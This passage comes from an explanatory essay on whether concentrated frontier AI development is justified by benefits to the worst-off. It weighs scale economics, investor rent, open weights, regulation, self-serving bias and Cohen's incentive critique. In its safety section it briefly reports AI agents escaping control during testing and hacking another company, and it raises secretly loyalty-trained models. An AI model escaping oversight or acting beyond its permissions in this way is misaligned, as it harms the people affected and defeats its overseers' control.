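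AI is only one possible cause of the fall in labour's share. Korinek and Stiglitz, writing before the present AI boom, noted that the share had already been falling for decades in the United States, partly because unions had weakened and labour law had changed. The share also doesn't show which workers gained or lost, since an AI researcher's million-dollar salary and a cleaner's wages both count as labour income. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean that workers earn less, either. If national income grew by 3 percent while labour's share fell from 50.5 to 49.6 percent, total pay would still rise by more than 1 percent.

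Employment figures do not yet point to mass replacement. HRD America reported that unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs had fallen by 6,000. Fortune reported in December that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or a little over one in a thousand American jobs. The count relies on companies' own explanations, and they may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. It also leaves out people who were never hired. Goldman estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend, though those jobs may not last once the data centres are finished.

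The labour share is low, but if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should also be rising unusually fast, and it is not. In the third quarter it was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Household surveys of income and wealth come out later than figures on pay and jobs, so they cannot yet show whether AI has made American households more unequal in 2026.

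A small effect might not show up in economic statistics in any case. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, considers modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. That rise in unemployment is smaller than the margin of error in a single month's rate.

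## Whether the gains require concentrated development

A medicine that a model helped to discover will treat a patient in Malawi equally well whether a private company or a public laboratory trained the model. The necessity premise is that a public laboratory, or any other less concentrated arrangement, could not have produced gains as large or as safe. Its defenders can give three reasons, each supporting a different kind of concentration. The scale that frontier AI requires is a reason to have few developers, the profit that investors expect for taking risks is a reason to let them keep the income, and safety is a reason to limit who can access the models and decide how they are used.

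### Economies of scale

A developer pays the cost of building a model once, however many people use it. If five companies each spend $10 billion on models of about the same quality, they spend $50 billion in total on something that could have cost $10 billion. A merged developer could also use all the chips and the best researchers to build one better model. Pooling researchers matters because research staff are among the largest costs of developing a model, and researchers at rival companies cannot freely share what they learn.

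This argument favours fewer developers, but it doesn't show that there should be only one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a simple test. If the revenue from a technology is more than double the cost of developing it, two developers can split the revenue and both still make money. With total revenue *R* and a development cost of *F* for each developer, the market has room for up to *R*/*F* developers. Revenue of $45 billion and a cost of $10 billion leave room for four. Competition would also lower prices, and if that reduced revenue to $32 billion, there would be room for only three. Because the limit depends on the ratio of revenue to cost, a model that costs $100 billion to develop does not require a monopoly if total revenue is $500 billion.

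Duplication also has some value. Most research spending goes on experiments, and five teams that each try a different method will learn more than one team that tries its favourite. Forethought adds that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Whether this is evidence against the need for scale depends on how Moonshot did it, which is disputed. American officials suspect distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model. A Moonshot executive denied this and credited the company's own architecture, as 吕 (2026) reports in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. If the executive is right, the frontier is cheaper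 to reach than the leaders' spending suggests, but if the officials are right, Moonshot's result still depended on someone paying to develop the leaders' models.

### Investment, private control and profit

People who invest in frontier AI may lose their money. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has a one in four chance of success. To break even on average, investors need to receive $40 billion when a project succeeds. The $30 billion profit on that project only covers the losses on three failures. So some very large profits may be necessary to attract investment.

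Investors don't necessarily need everything they get. If success would bring in $100 billion, a government could take 60 percent and the project would still break even on average. At 70 percent, investors would receive only $30 billion and should refuse. They also want compensation for waiting and for bearing risk, so the true limit is below 60 percent. Nobody knows the odds precisely, but any return above what was needed to attract the investment is what economists call rent, and in principle a government can tax it without losing the investment. The historical record suggests that the necessary share can be small. Nordhaus estimates that American innovators kept about 2 percent of the value they created. They went on innovating, though they might have innovated more for a larger share.

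Defenders of the profit ground often run together three claims:

- *Somebody has to invest a great deal.* The figures on chips and data centres leave little doubt about this.
- *The investor has to be private.* Private investors may be quicker to abandon a failing project, but governments can usually borrow more cheaply and do not have to recover the cost from customers.
- *Profits have to be as high as they are now, or as high as investors now expect.* This needs evidence that investors would withdraw if they kept less, as well as an answer to Cohen's question of whether they could justify doing so.

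OpenAI's *Our principles* makes the first claim. OpenAI defends its purchases of huge amounts of compute, which it admits look weird, by saying that widely shared prosperity requires far more infrastructure at a far lower cost. That is a reason for somebody to build data centres, but it would apply equally to a public utility.

Amodei makes a more surprising challenge to the third claim in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He thinks governments were generally right to treat growth as fragile and worry that taxes would slow it, but that powerful AI may make growth very fast and robust while inequality becomes extreme. The hard part would then be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits". If people permanently lose work, he suggests funding income support through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. If he is right about growth, the profit ground gets weaker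 as AI improves. It is stronger in the meantime, while high returns are still needed to attract the investment that workers' wages depend on, as Albrecht argues.

### Safety and the worst-off

Having fewer developers might make AI safer. Each would worry less about being overtaken during testing, inspectors would have fewer laboratories to visit, and thieves would have fewer models to steal. The distributive version of this argument also relies on the claim that poor people are least able to survive a catastrophe or recover from one, so they have the most to gain from preventing it.

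The evidence for that addition comes from other kinds of disaster. Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Unbreakable*, a World Bank report, that the poorest fifth of people in each country suffer 11 percent of the asset losses from natural disasters but 47 percent of the losses in well-being. They lose little property because they have little, but they may have to eat less or take a child out of school. The Covid pandemic is a closer parallel to an engineered virus. The World Bank estimated that it pushed about 70 million people into extreme poverty in 2020. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose. Yet the poorest countries did not always have the highest death rates, partly because their populations are young.

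None of this measures a catastrophe caused by AI. A cyberattack on banks might barely affect a farmer without a bank account, at least until food prices rose. If everyone died, earlier differences in wealth would no longer matter. The distributive argument is most convincing for disasters that many people survive, such as a pandemic or an economic collapse.

Defenders of concentration also have to show that it reduces the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh any loss to the worst-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst-off would have 12 under concentrated development and 15 under a dispersed arrangement, and that a catastrophe would leave them with 2 in either case. If the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent under concentration, their expected position is 11.5. The dispersed arrangement is better for them if its risk is below about 27 percent. If we instead score the catastrophe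 at −100, perhaps because it also ruins the lives of their descendants, the dispersed arrangement is better only if its risk is below about 7.5 percent. People who agree about how AI companies behave can therefore disagree about concentration because they differ on how bad a catastrophe would be.

Events in 2026 suggest that a handful of developers is enough for a dangerous race. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk all said in September that development needs to slow down, but that competition, the profit motive and opposition from President Trump were obstacles. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI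 could outpace human control*. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped control during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

One could conclude that the industry is still not concentrated enough and should merge, or that it needs common rules. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a letter in which 1,324 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An agreement on pacing is easier to reach among five companies than among fifty, which is an advantage of having few developers. But it would work by limiting what the companies do, and they could remain separate.

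### One project or several

Some people seriously propose combining all work on artificial general intelligence in the United States and its allies into a single project. Forethought thinks this would probably do more harm than good. It stresses that it is unsure, but says no one should be very confident that centralising would be good.

A single project would have no Western rival to race against. However, rivals also have reasons to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research to appear responsible. The effect on the race with China is even harder to predict. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and pooling its chips would extend the lead to twelve. The project could then pause for six months to test a dangerous system and still be six months ahead. But if China responded by merging its own developers and also gained six months, the extra time would disappear.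 A project justified by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could expect the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might try harder and sooner. Critics think Forethought's view underrates the security case for merging, since every additional project adds people who could leak secrets or spy. The reply is that the government could protect perhaps two to five projects to a very high standard, and that a merged project might employ as many people as the separate ones did together.

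Forethought opposes a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell good AI soon and cheaply, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if its leaders had secretly trained the models to be loyal to them. The project would also be closer to the American government, which would make a coup easier. Its founders could require it to share its models with private companies that would compete to sell them. But a later government could drop that requirement, whereas competing AI companies would still have to sell their models to keep their customers.

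How much this matters depends on how likely one thinks AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent and thought merging the projects would halve it might reasonably accept a greater risk of tyranny. Forethought also thinks the number of projects matters less than how well a government designs or regulates them.

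A defender of the present industry can use these arguments against a merger, but they are reasons to have more developers, so they also count against the necessity premise if someone proposes ten developers instead of five. Governments could promote competition without requiring every newcomer to repeat the leader's spending. To keep a leader from pulling too far ahead, Forethought suggests requiring it to offer cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Weights are the trained parameters, and effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in method.) Prices would probably fall, and more firms could build on the leader's work. But the leader would have less to gain from being first, and there would be more copies of capable models to steal.

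### Public and international projects

Governments could fund a laboratory that competes with private companies instead of replacing them, as public universities compete with private ones. A rich country could afford this. The Planetary Society estimates that the Apollo programme cost about $257 billion in 2020 dollars. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, that would pay for six or seven of them, more than three times the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The project would also have to replace its chips every few years and pay researchers enough to leave companies that offer them shares.

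Whether such a laboratory produced gains as large as those from private ones would depend on its management, and there is no example at the frontier to judge by. It could help the worst-off by choosing its work according to need. A malaria vaccine, for example, has a small market but a huge benefit, and a public laboratory could work on it first and then supply it at cost. The laboratory could also give priority to military work, and citizens would have little say in that if the state that owned it were undemocratic, a risk Furendal warns about.

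An international project would give other countries a say. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a collection of unfinished work, drafts a treaty in plain English. Its author tentatively considers such a project feasible and desirable, but admits that the details are almost certainly wrong. Someone could accept this view and still doubt a single Western project, because dividing control among several governments would partly address the worry about power. However, negotiations would take time, and poor countries would benefit from the project's AI only if the treaty gave them access or votes.

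### Open-weight models

Open weights spread access even when a single rich company trained the model. A university in Sierra Leone could train an open model further in Krio without waiting for an American company to see a market there. It would still need computers and electricity, and the largest open models need a great deal of both.

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter urging the American government not to restrict open-weight models. The signatories argued that competition keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". On safety, they argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that many researchers can look for faults in an open model. They conceded that a developer cannot take back released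 weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Amodei replied within days in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that Anthropic had ever supported a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants export controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population takes years.

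This is the most serious objection to open weights, and it matters a great deal to people in countries that would get the vaccine last. *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* similarly estimates that openly releasing models able to help make bioweapons would cause many deaths in expectation under present defences. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA would reduce the risk, and much better biodefence could eventually remove it. The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes as antirez, replies that leaks are the greater danger. One employee could steal a closed model, which is a few terabytes of data, possibly before anyone has finished testing it. Companies usually release open models after testing, when customers have already been using similar closed ones for some time. Developers could also leave dangerous parts of biology out of the training data. Both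 positions would allow open release of models that cannot help with a bioweapon. The risk of leaks is a reason to guard closed models better, but it does not make it safe to release a dangerous model openly.

Open weights could also reduce investment at the frontier. Suppose a model costs $8 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until a free model matches it. Its developer needs a four-month lead to recover the cost. If distillation shortens the lead to three months, the developer loses $2 billion and may not build the next model. The public therefore has a reason, as the developer does, to restrict large-scale distillation. But this argument only justifies protecting a lead of a few months, not keeping older models closed forever.

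Nearly everyone in this dispute had money at stake. 吕 goes through the interests of several parties:

| Party | Position in July 2026 | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Signed the letter | Sells chips, and more people running models means more demand |
| Microsoft | Signed | Owns a large stake in OpenAI but also rents computing power to users of open models |
| Meta | Signed | Giving models away undercuts what closed rivals can charge |
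| Venture capital firms | Signed | Their start-ups cannot afford to train large models themselves |
| OpenAI | Signed late | Planned share offering, with a valuation based on closed models |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | Planned share offering, with a valuation based on closed models |

Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Google, which sells closed models and rents out computing power, also signed days late. He thinks the two companies reconsidered because coverage had come to focus on their absence. Willison counted 235 signatories on the letter by early August.

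The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of distilling its model Claude, using 25,000 fake accounts to hold 29 million exchanges with it. Masnick considers the complaint hypocritical because Anthropic trained its own models on other people's books. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also warned policymakers about powerful open models and distillation two days before the letter appeared. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could end up protecting the largest companies from competitors.

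Both sides had interests at stake, but that does not make their arguments false. The answer to the question about viruses does not depend on who sells chips. Testing each model before release, as Amodei proposes, is a sensible way to find that answer, provided the testers are independent of the companies.

### Regulated private firms

The least radical alternative poses the most serious challenge to the necessity premise. A government could let the same companies keep their researchers and data centres, but test their models and tax their profits. All the economies of scale would remain. Investors would need to keep enough of the profits to justify the risk, but they would not need to decide alone which models are safe to sell. Testing would delay some releases and add costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a small one.

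Amodei wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse him of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance. The threshold partly addresses that charge, since smaller models would be exempt and Anthropic would have to submit its own models for testing. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost of complying with the rules, while the established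 companies would already be used to them.

Altman told a summit in India in February 2026 that democratising AI was the only fair and safe path, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared both AI escaping human control and what frightened people might do to prevent it. He said some people are so preoccupied with the danger that they would "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", which could leave control with a few companies or people. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, reads this as a veiled reference to Amodei, whom Altman did not name.

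By September, Altman and Amodei sounded more alike. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that Altman named loss of control and concentrated power as the two biggest risks and welcomed a federal safety framework. When Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News. Bolt (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* that Amodei was uneasy about private control but preferred joint governance to control by government alone.

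Altman and Amodei still disagree about which kind of concentration to fear, and each man's answer suits his company. Altman emphasises access, and OpenAI has about a billion users it can sell more to. He says much less about dispersing development. OpenAI keeps its most powerful models closed, and Stan (2026) explains in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that his "democratic AI" is a contest in which the United States and its allies must build the technology before authoritarian governments do. Amodei emphasises dangerous uses. His rules might stop open-weight models, but Anthropic has released none. Under either man's proposals, the same few companies would still develop and own frontier AI.

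Altman's fear of misplaced safety powers is plausible, particularly for people outside the United States. On 12 June 2026, shortly after Amodei's essay appeared, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Although this was not the system of independent tests that Amodei had proposed, a clinic in Malawi that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access through a decision in Washington, where its patients have no vote, while a clinic running an open-weight model on its own computer would have kept using it.

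## The charge that the argument is self-serving

Altman and Amodei each favour policies that suit their own companies, and some critics think this is reason enough to dismiss what they say about the poor. But calling an argument self-serving can mean three things. It can mean that the speakers profit if people believe them, or that their stake has distorted their judgement, so that they sincerely believe something false. It can also mean that they make one of the premises true themselves, as investors do when they warn that they will stop investing if a government taxes them more.

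### How much an interested witness counts

A profit motive does not make an argument wrong, and rejecting a claim merely because of its source is known as the genetic fallacy. A company that sells a vaccine may be right that it works, and trial data can settle the question. Similarly, the fall in the price of HIV drugs is evidence about how benefits spread, no matter who cites it.

The motive matters more when we have to take someone's word. Outsiders cannot see how far a company would cut its research if it kept less of its profits, so they often rely on what its executives tell them. An executive's claim is weaker evidence the more likely she would be to make it even if it were false.

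Suppose we think there is an even chance that only a few private companies could develop frontier AI well. There is a 95 percent chance that an executive at one of them would say so if it were true, and a 90 percent chance if it were false. Hearing her say it should raise our confidence only from 50 to 51 percent. If there is an 80 percent chance that an engineer with no stake would say it if it were true, and a 20 percent chance if it were false, hearing him say it should raise our confidence to 80 percent. And if the executive admits that other arrangements would work, our confidence should fall to about 33 percent, because she had good reason to keep quiet.

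By this reasoning, Amodei's remark that he is uncomfortable with the concentration of power deserves more weight than a remark in his industry's favour. It still doesn't deserve much weight, because a reputation for candour can help a company with customers, recruits and regulators.

### Experiments on self-serving judgement

People can also mislead themselves. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which people's judgements of fairness shifted towards whatever would benefit them. In the best known, pairs of participants bargained over a motorcycle accident in Texas. One played the injured motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and knew the other had too.

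Before bargaining, each player guessed how much a judge had awarded and said what settlement a neutral person would consider fair. They earned a dollar if their guess was within $5,000 of the award. They then had half an hour to agree, with one real dollar at stake for every $10,000 in the case. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to agree, the driver had to pay the judge's figure of $30,560.

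The first version of the experiment involved 80 undergraduates and 80 law students. According to Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, players on the motorcyclist's side guessed an award $14,527 higher, on average, than players on the driver's side. Their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Pairs who disagreed more took longer to settle and were more likely to fail to reach a settlement.

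In a later version, some players learned their roles at the start, and others only after they had read the evidence and made their guesses. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, explains that the researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they had already made. Babcock and Loewenstein conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively and causes negotiations to fail.

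An older experiment bears more directly on distributive justice. Participants heard that one person had worked at a task for seven hours and received $25, and that another had worked for ten. They then said what the second person should get. Those who had worked the ten hours themselves asked for $35.24 on average, while those who had worked the seven thought $30.29 was fair. Neither answer was absurd, since strictly proportional pay would be $35.71 and equal pay would be $25. Each group leaned towards the reasonable principle that favoured it, and a sincere AI investor might likewise find mild prioritarianism more convincing than the difference principle.

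Babcock and Loewenstein also found the bias among professional negotiators. They asked school board presidents and teachers' union leaders in Pennsylvania to list nearby towns comparable to their own, since salaries in such towns help determine what teachers should earn. Scientific American's *A fun DIY science goodie* reports that the presidents consistently listed towns with low salaries, while the union leaders favoured towns that paid more. The necessity premise leaves similar room to choose a comparison. A defender of concentrated AI development can compare it with a slow government bureaucracy, and a critic can compare it with a perfectly managed public laboratory.

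Listing the weaknesses in one's own case can reduce self-serving bias. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) repeated the motorcycle negotiation with 98 business students and asked half of them to do this before bargaining. The gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,676 among those students and $21,783 among the rest. Only 4 percent of the pairs who listed weaknesses failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

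Later results are less encouraging. Stark and Milyavsky had 468 law students act as lawyers for one side of the case instead of playing the parties. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in the students' predictions of the award, but not in their judgements of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also describe a study in which a similar exercise did not reduce overconfidence among practising lawyers with real cases.

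So it would be surprising if people with billions of dollars at stake judged the fairness of their own industry without bias. But nobody has run these experiments on AI executives, and their beliefs may have come before their interests. In the motorcycle case, chance decided who played which role, so the role must have caused the difference. Amodei, however, chose to run an AI company, and people who already believed that AI would help the poor were more likely to start one.

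### Cohen's critique of incentives

Even unbiased speakers may be unable to justify what they are asking for. Cohen (1991), in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*, makes this objection to a British tax cut. In 1988 Nigel Lawson, the chancellor of the exchequer, lowered the top rate of income tax from 60 to 40 percent. Put as an argument, a common defence of the cut runs as follows:

1. A society should allow inequalities that make the worst-off better off.
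2. Talented rich people produce more when the top rate is 40 percent than when it is 60 percent, and the worst-off gain as a result.
3. So the government should not raise the rate back to 60 percent.

Cohen accepted the principle and did not dispute the facts. He proposed an *interpersonal test*, under which an argument fully justifies a policy only if any member of society could offer it to any other. Most arguments about incentives discuss the rich in the third person and treat their behavior as a given. Cohen asked what happens when a rich person makes the argument to a poor one.

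His most vivid example is a kidnapping. Children should be with their parents, and this kidnapper will return the child only if the parents pay, so they should pay. A family friend could sensibly give them that advice. The kidnapper could make the same argument, but it would not justify his demand, since the second premise is true only because he is holding the child.

Cohen argues that highly paid managers, like kidnappers, make their own premise true, though he does not say they are as bad. If a manager tells an unemployed woman that he will work less at the higher tax rate and that this will make her poorer, she can ask why he would work less when he would still be much better off than she is. He cannot answer that the inequality is necessary to help her, because he and others like him make it necessary. Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (1)* (2009) calls this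 use of the argument essentially blackmail. She may still be wise to accept the lower tax, just as the parents may be wise to pay the ransom.

The objection does not apply to people who *cannot* work as hard for less, although Cohen thinks there are few of them once we set aside habit and the belief that they deserve more. It also does not apply to an overworked surgeon who would be worse off than other people without her high pay, since the pay only makes up for the burden. If someone is bluffing and would work just as hard at the higher rate, the second premise is false.

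The philosopher Samuel Scheffler objected that people cannot summon some motives at will. A runner may need a rival to reach her fastest time, and perhaps some people need the prospect of wealth in the same way. Cohen conceded that he had not disproved this, though he pointed out that the runner is not running for money.

The objection also doesn't apply to people who claim to deserve their fortunes or to own whatever their labour brings on the market. But an AI founder who gives that reply is no longer relying on the argument from benefit, since he would claim the money even if it did nothing for the worst-off.

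### Founders, staff and investors

Cohen's objection changes how we should read the earlier example of three ways to develop AI. Arrangement C, binding sharing, gave the three groups 18, 28 and 70. The total was 18 units lower than without sharing because people invested less. If everyone had invested as much as they would without sharing, the extra 18 units could have been split equally between the two lower groups, giving 27, 37 and 70. The best-off would have had the same as under C, and the worst-off would have had 50% more. If the best-off are the ones who invested less, only their own choices make this arrangement infeasible.

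The objection applies most clearly to founders. A founder who says "we will build this only if we become extremely rich" may be predicting accurately. But he would still be rich with a tenth of the money, and he would have some of the most interesting work in the world, so he can hardly claim that it is a special burden.

Staff are in a similar position. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year at an AI company and could do the same work at a public laboratory for $200,000. If she and her colleagues refuse to move, a defender of the industry can truthfully say that the public laboratory could not attract enough talent. The researchers cannot offer this as a justification, because their own refusal causes the shortage. They may have better reasons, such as a belief that the company is more careful about safety.

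Investors are harder to judge, and Cohen deliberately left returns on capital out of his lectures. A return that only makes up for the risk of failure is not like a ransom, because an investor who accepted less would lose money on average. An investor may also be managing the pensions of nurses and bus drivers, who are not rich. Cohen's question applies more naturally to rent, which is any return beyond what investors needed to fund the project.

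Cohen illustrates the limits of his test with the "gnomes of Zurich", a British nickname for the foreign bankers whose reactions constrained economic policy in the 1960s. Governments had to placate the bankers, but nobody thought it appropriate to ask them to justify themselves, because the bankers did not belong to the same community. Malawi's government may have to treat an American AI company the same way. Whether the company owes Malawians a justification depends on whether it and they belong to the same community, a question Cohen leaves open.

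### Institutions, motives and rivals

One worry about Cohen's view is that it is too demanding. Crooked Timber's *Justice for we but not for me* (2009) compares the people he has in mind to a boy at a bus stop with $10 in his pocket, next to someone who has only $1. If that gap is enough to stop the boy from sincerely affirming the difference principle, almost nobody could affirm it, though it might still be true. Cohen replies that everyone may pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent, but he doubts that such a modest right could justify extremes of luxury and want.

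Followers of Rawls reply that principles of justice apply to institutions, not to personal motives. On this view, a just state sets the taxes and rules, and people may then choose their jobs and hours. A researcher who works less after a tax rise does nothing unjust, even if the poor end up worse off. Some Rawlsians add that a rule about motives could not be a rule of justice, because nobody could tell who was following it. Cohen held, in a passage quoted in New Left Review, that justice in distribution concerns "the upshot of structure and choices alike". If two societies have the same tax laws but the poor do worse in one because its rich people are greedier, he would call that society less just.

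The Rawlsian reply is appealing for ordinary workers, who could not plan their careers around the worst-off without giving up much of their freedom. It gives less protection to a large AI company, which helps choose the institutions. If the company lobbies successfully against a tax on its profits, it has changed the rules that Rawls's principles are supposed to govern. Gabriel holds that developers have a duty not to undermine just institutions, and that duty would apply to the lobbying even if their salaries and dividends were a private matter.

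Companies can also reply that competition leaves them little choice. A developer that offered investors half the usual return would raise less money, lose its best researchers and soon fall behind. The worst-off would gain nothing if a greedier company took its place.

Cohen considered a similar excuse. A member of a large gang of kidnappers could truthfully say that the child would stay captive whatever he did. That might make him less responsible, but it would not justify the gang's demand. Cohen said that his main target was the argument rather than the people who use it.

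Competition is a better excuse for a company than for a kidnapper, because the company may do some good by staying in the market. But it excuses a company only from doing what it cannot do alone. A company that says it would share if its competitors did has a reason to support a tax on every developer, since its rivals would have to pay too. Foreign rivals complicate this because a national tax would not bind them. Still, a company that blames competition for not sharing while lobbying against a common rule helps create the pressure it complains about.

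### AI Now on the promise of AGI

Critics of the industry usually focus less on the logic of incentives than on how companies benefit now from talk about the future. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the industry's power, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all other arguments". The institute meant that AGI is so abstract and absolute a goal that pursuing it takes priority over all other aims and means.

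AI Now gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not set up to coordinate on climate change. By this reasoning, society should build more data centres because AGI has the best chance of solving the problem. AI Now replies that this leaves out political will, international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes. It adds that people who promoted earlier technical fixes at least had to show how the technology would work, whereas promoters of AGI merely assert that everything will change.

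AI Now thinks the promise mainly benefits the few companies that already control the data and computing power, because it keeps investment flowing to them. Warnings about extinction can have the same effect by making AI sound all-powerful and encouraging the idea of an arms race with China. People with practical knowledge lose out, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals use AI. These stories present workers as people the transformation will happen to, although workers know a lot about how it could go well.

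In 2025 AI Now also doubted that AGI was near, citing the "shallowness" of models at the time and a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Progress since then has made these doubts outdated. The models of late 2026 carry out long tasks on their own and contribute to scientific research, so critics can no longer dismiss the promise as marketing for a shallow product.

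AI Now's political points do not depend on doubts about whether AI can transform medicine and work. If it can, who decides how to use it matters more, and AI Now itself expected AGI to concentrate power further. A very large benefit doesn't override every other aim, because a society can often pursue the benefit in several ways. The complaint that nobody explains how AGI would help is too sweeping, at least for health, where Amodei describes specific routes from research to patients. It is more justified for general promises of abundance.

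In a related op-ed, Glickman, Kak and Myers West argue that the idea of an arms race makes any limit on AI companies look unpatriotic. They add that governments that promoted national monopolies made some people very rich but rarely brought broad renewal.

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, makes a sharper accusation. It says that a focus on the distant future "conveniently" picks out risks that do not threaten present profits, since companies keep earning if AI stays under control and profits no longer matter if it destroys humanity. This argument was more convincing before leading developers began to ask for rules that could stop them from releasing a model, because a blocked release would cost the developer money immediately.

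### Basic income as legitimation

The academic critique of basic income concerns the delivery premise. Bélisle-Pipon (2025) argues in *AI, universal basic income, and power* that technology leaders such as Musk and Altman support a universal basic income partly to get the public to accept AI everywhere. He uses the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of *symbolic violence*, domination that works because the people under it accept it as natural and legitimate.

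Bélisle-Pipon argues that basic income proposals present the owners of AI as generous providers and everyone else as passive recipients. He thinks the payment makes the disruption seem manageable, draws attention away from who owns the technology, and comes to look like the best people can hope for. He would prefer what he calls computational justice, under which people everywhere could use AI and help develop and govern it. He notes that supporters of basic income have not directly invoked the difference principle, but he finds their reasoning a "curious application" of it.

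As evidence, Bélisle-Pipon cites a trial that Altman helped fund. Between 2020 and 2023, the research group OpenResearch gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes and $50 a month to a control group. The larger payment helped people pay for housing and groceries, but it did not significantly improve their education, their overall health or the quality of their jobs. He concludes that support for the policy looks more ideological and self-serving than beneficial.

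That conclusion goes too far. Help with rent and food benefits poor people even if it doesn't change their careers. The trial also took place in an economy where most people could find work, so it provides little evidence about a basic income for people whom AI has replaced. And a man who wanted only to make basic income look good would have been unwise to pay for a careful trial.

The theory of symbolic violence has its own problem, because people's opinions of a basic income cannot count against the critic who uses it. He can say that those who reject the income have seen through it and that those who welcome it have mistaken domination for kindness. But his point about ownership, which Hertz also makes, does not depend on the theory. People who are grateful for a basic income may stop asking whether another arrangement would do more for them.

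### What companies give up

Defenders of the industry can point to people in it who act against their own financial interests. In January 2026 all seven of Anthropic's co-founders pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*). Forbes estimated that each had about $3.7 billion, so together they would give away almost $21 billion and each would keep about $740 million. The amount donated could roughly double if investors valued Anthropic at $350 billion, as they reportedly discussed doing. Other employees have promised to donate shares, and the company says it will match their gifts.

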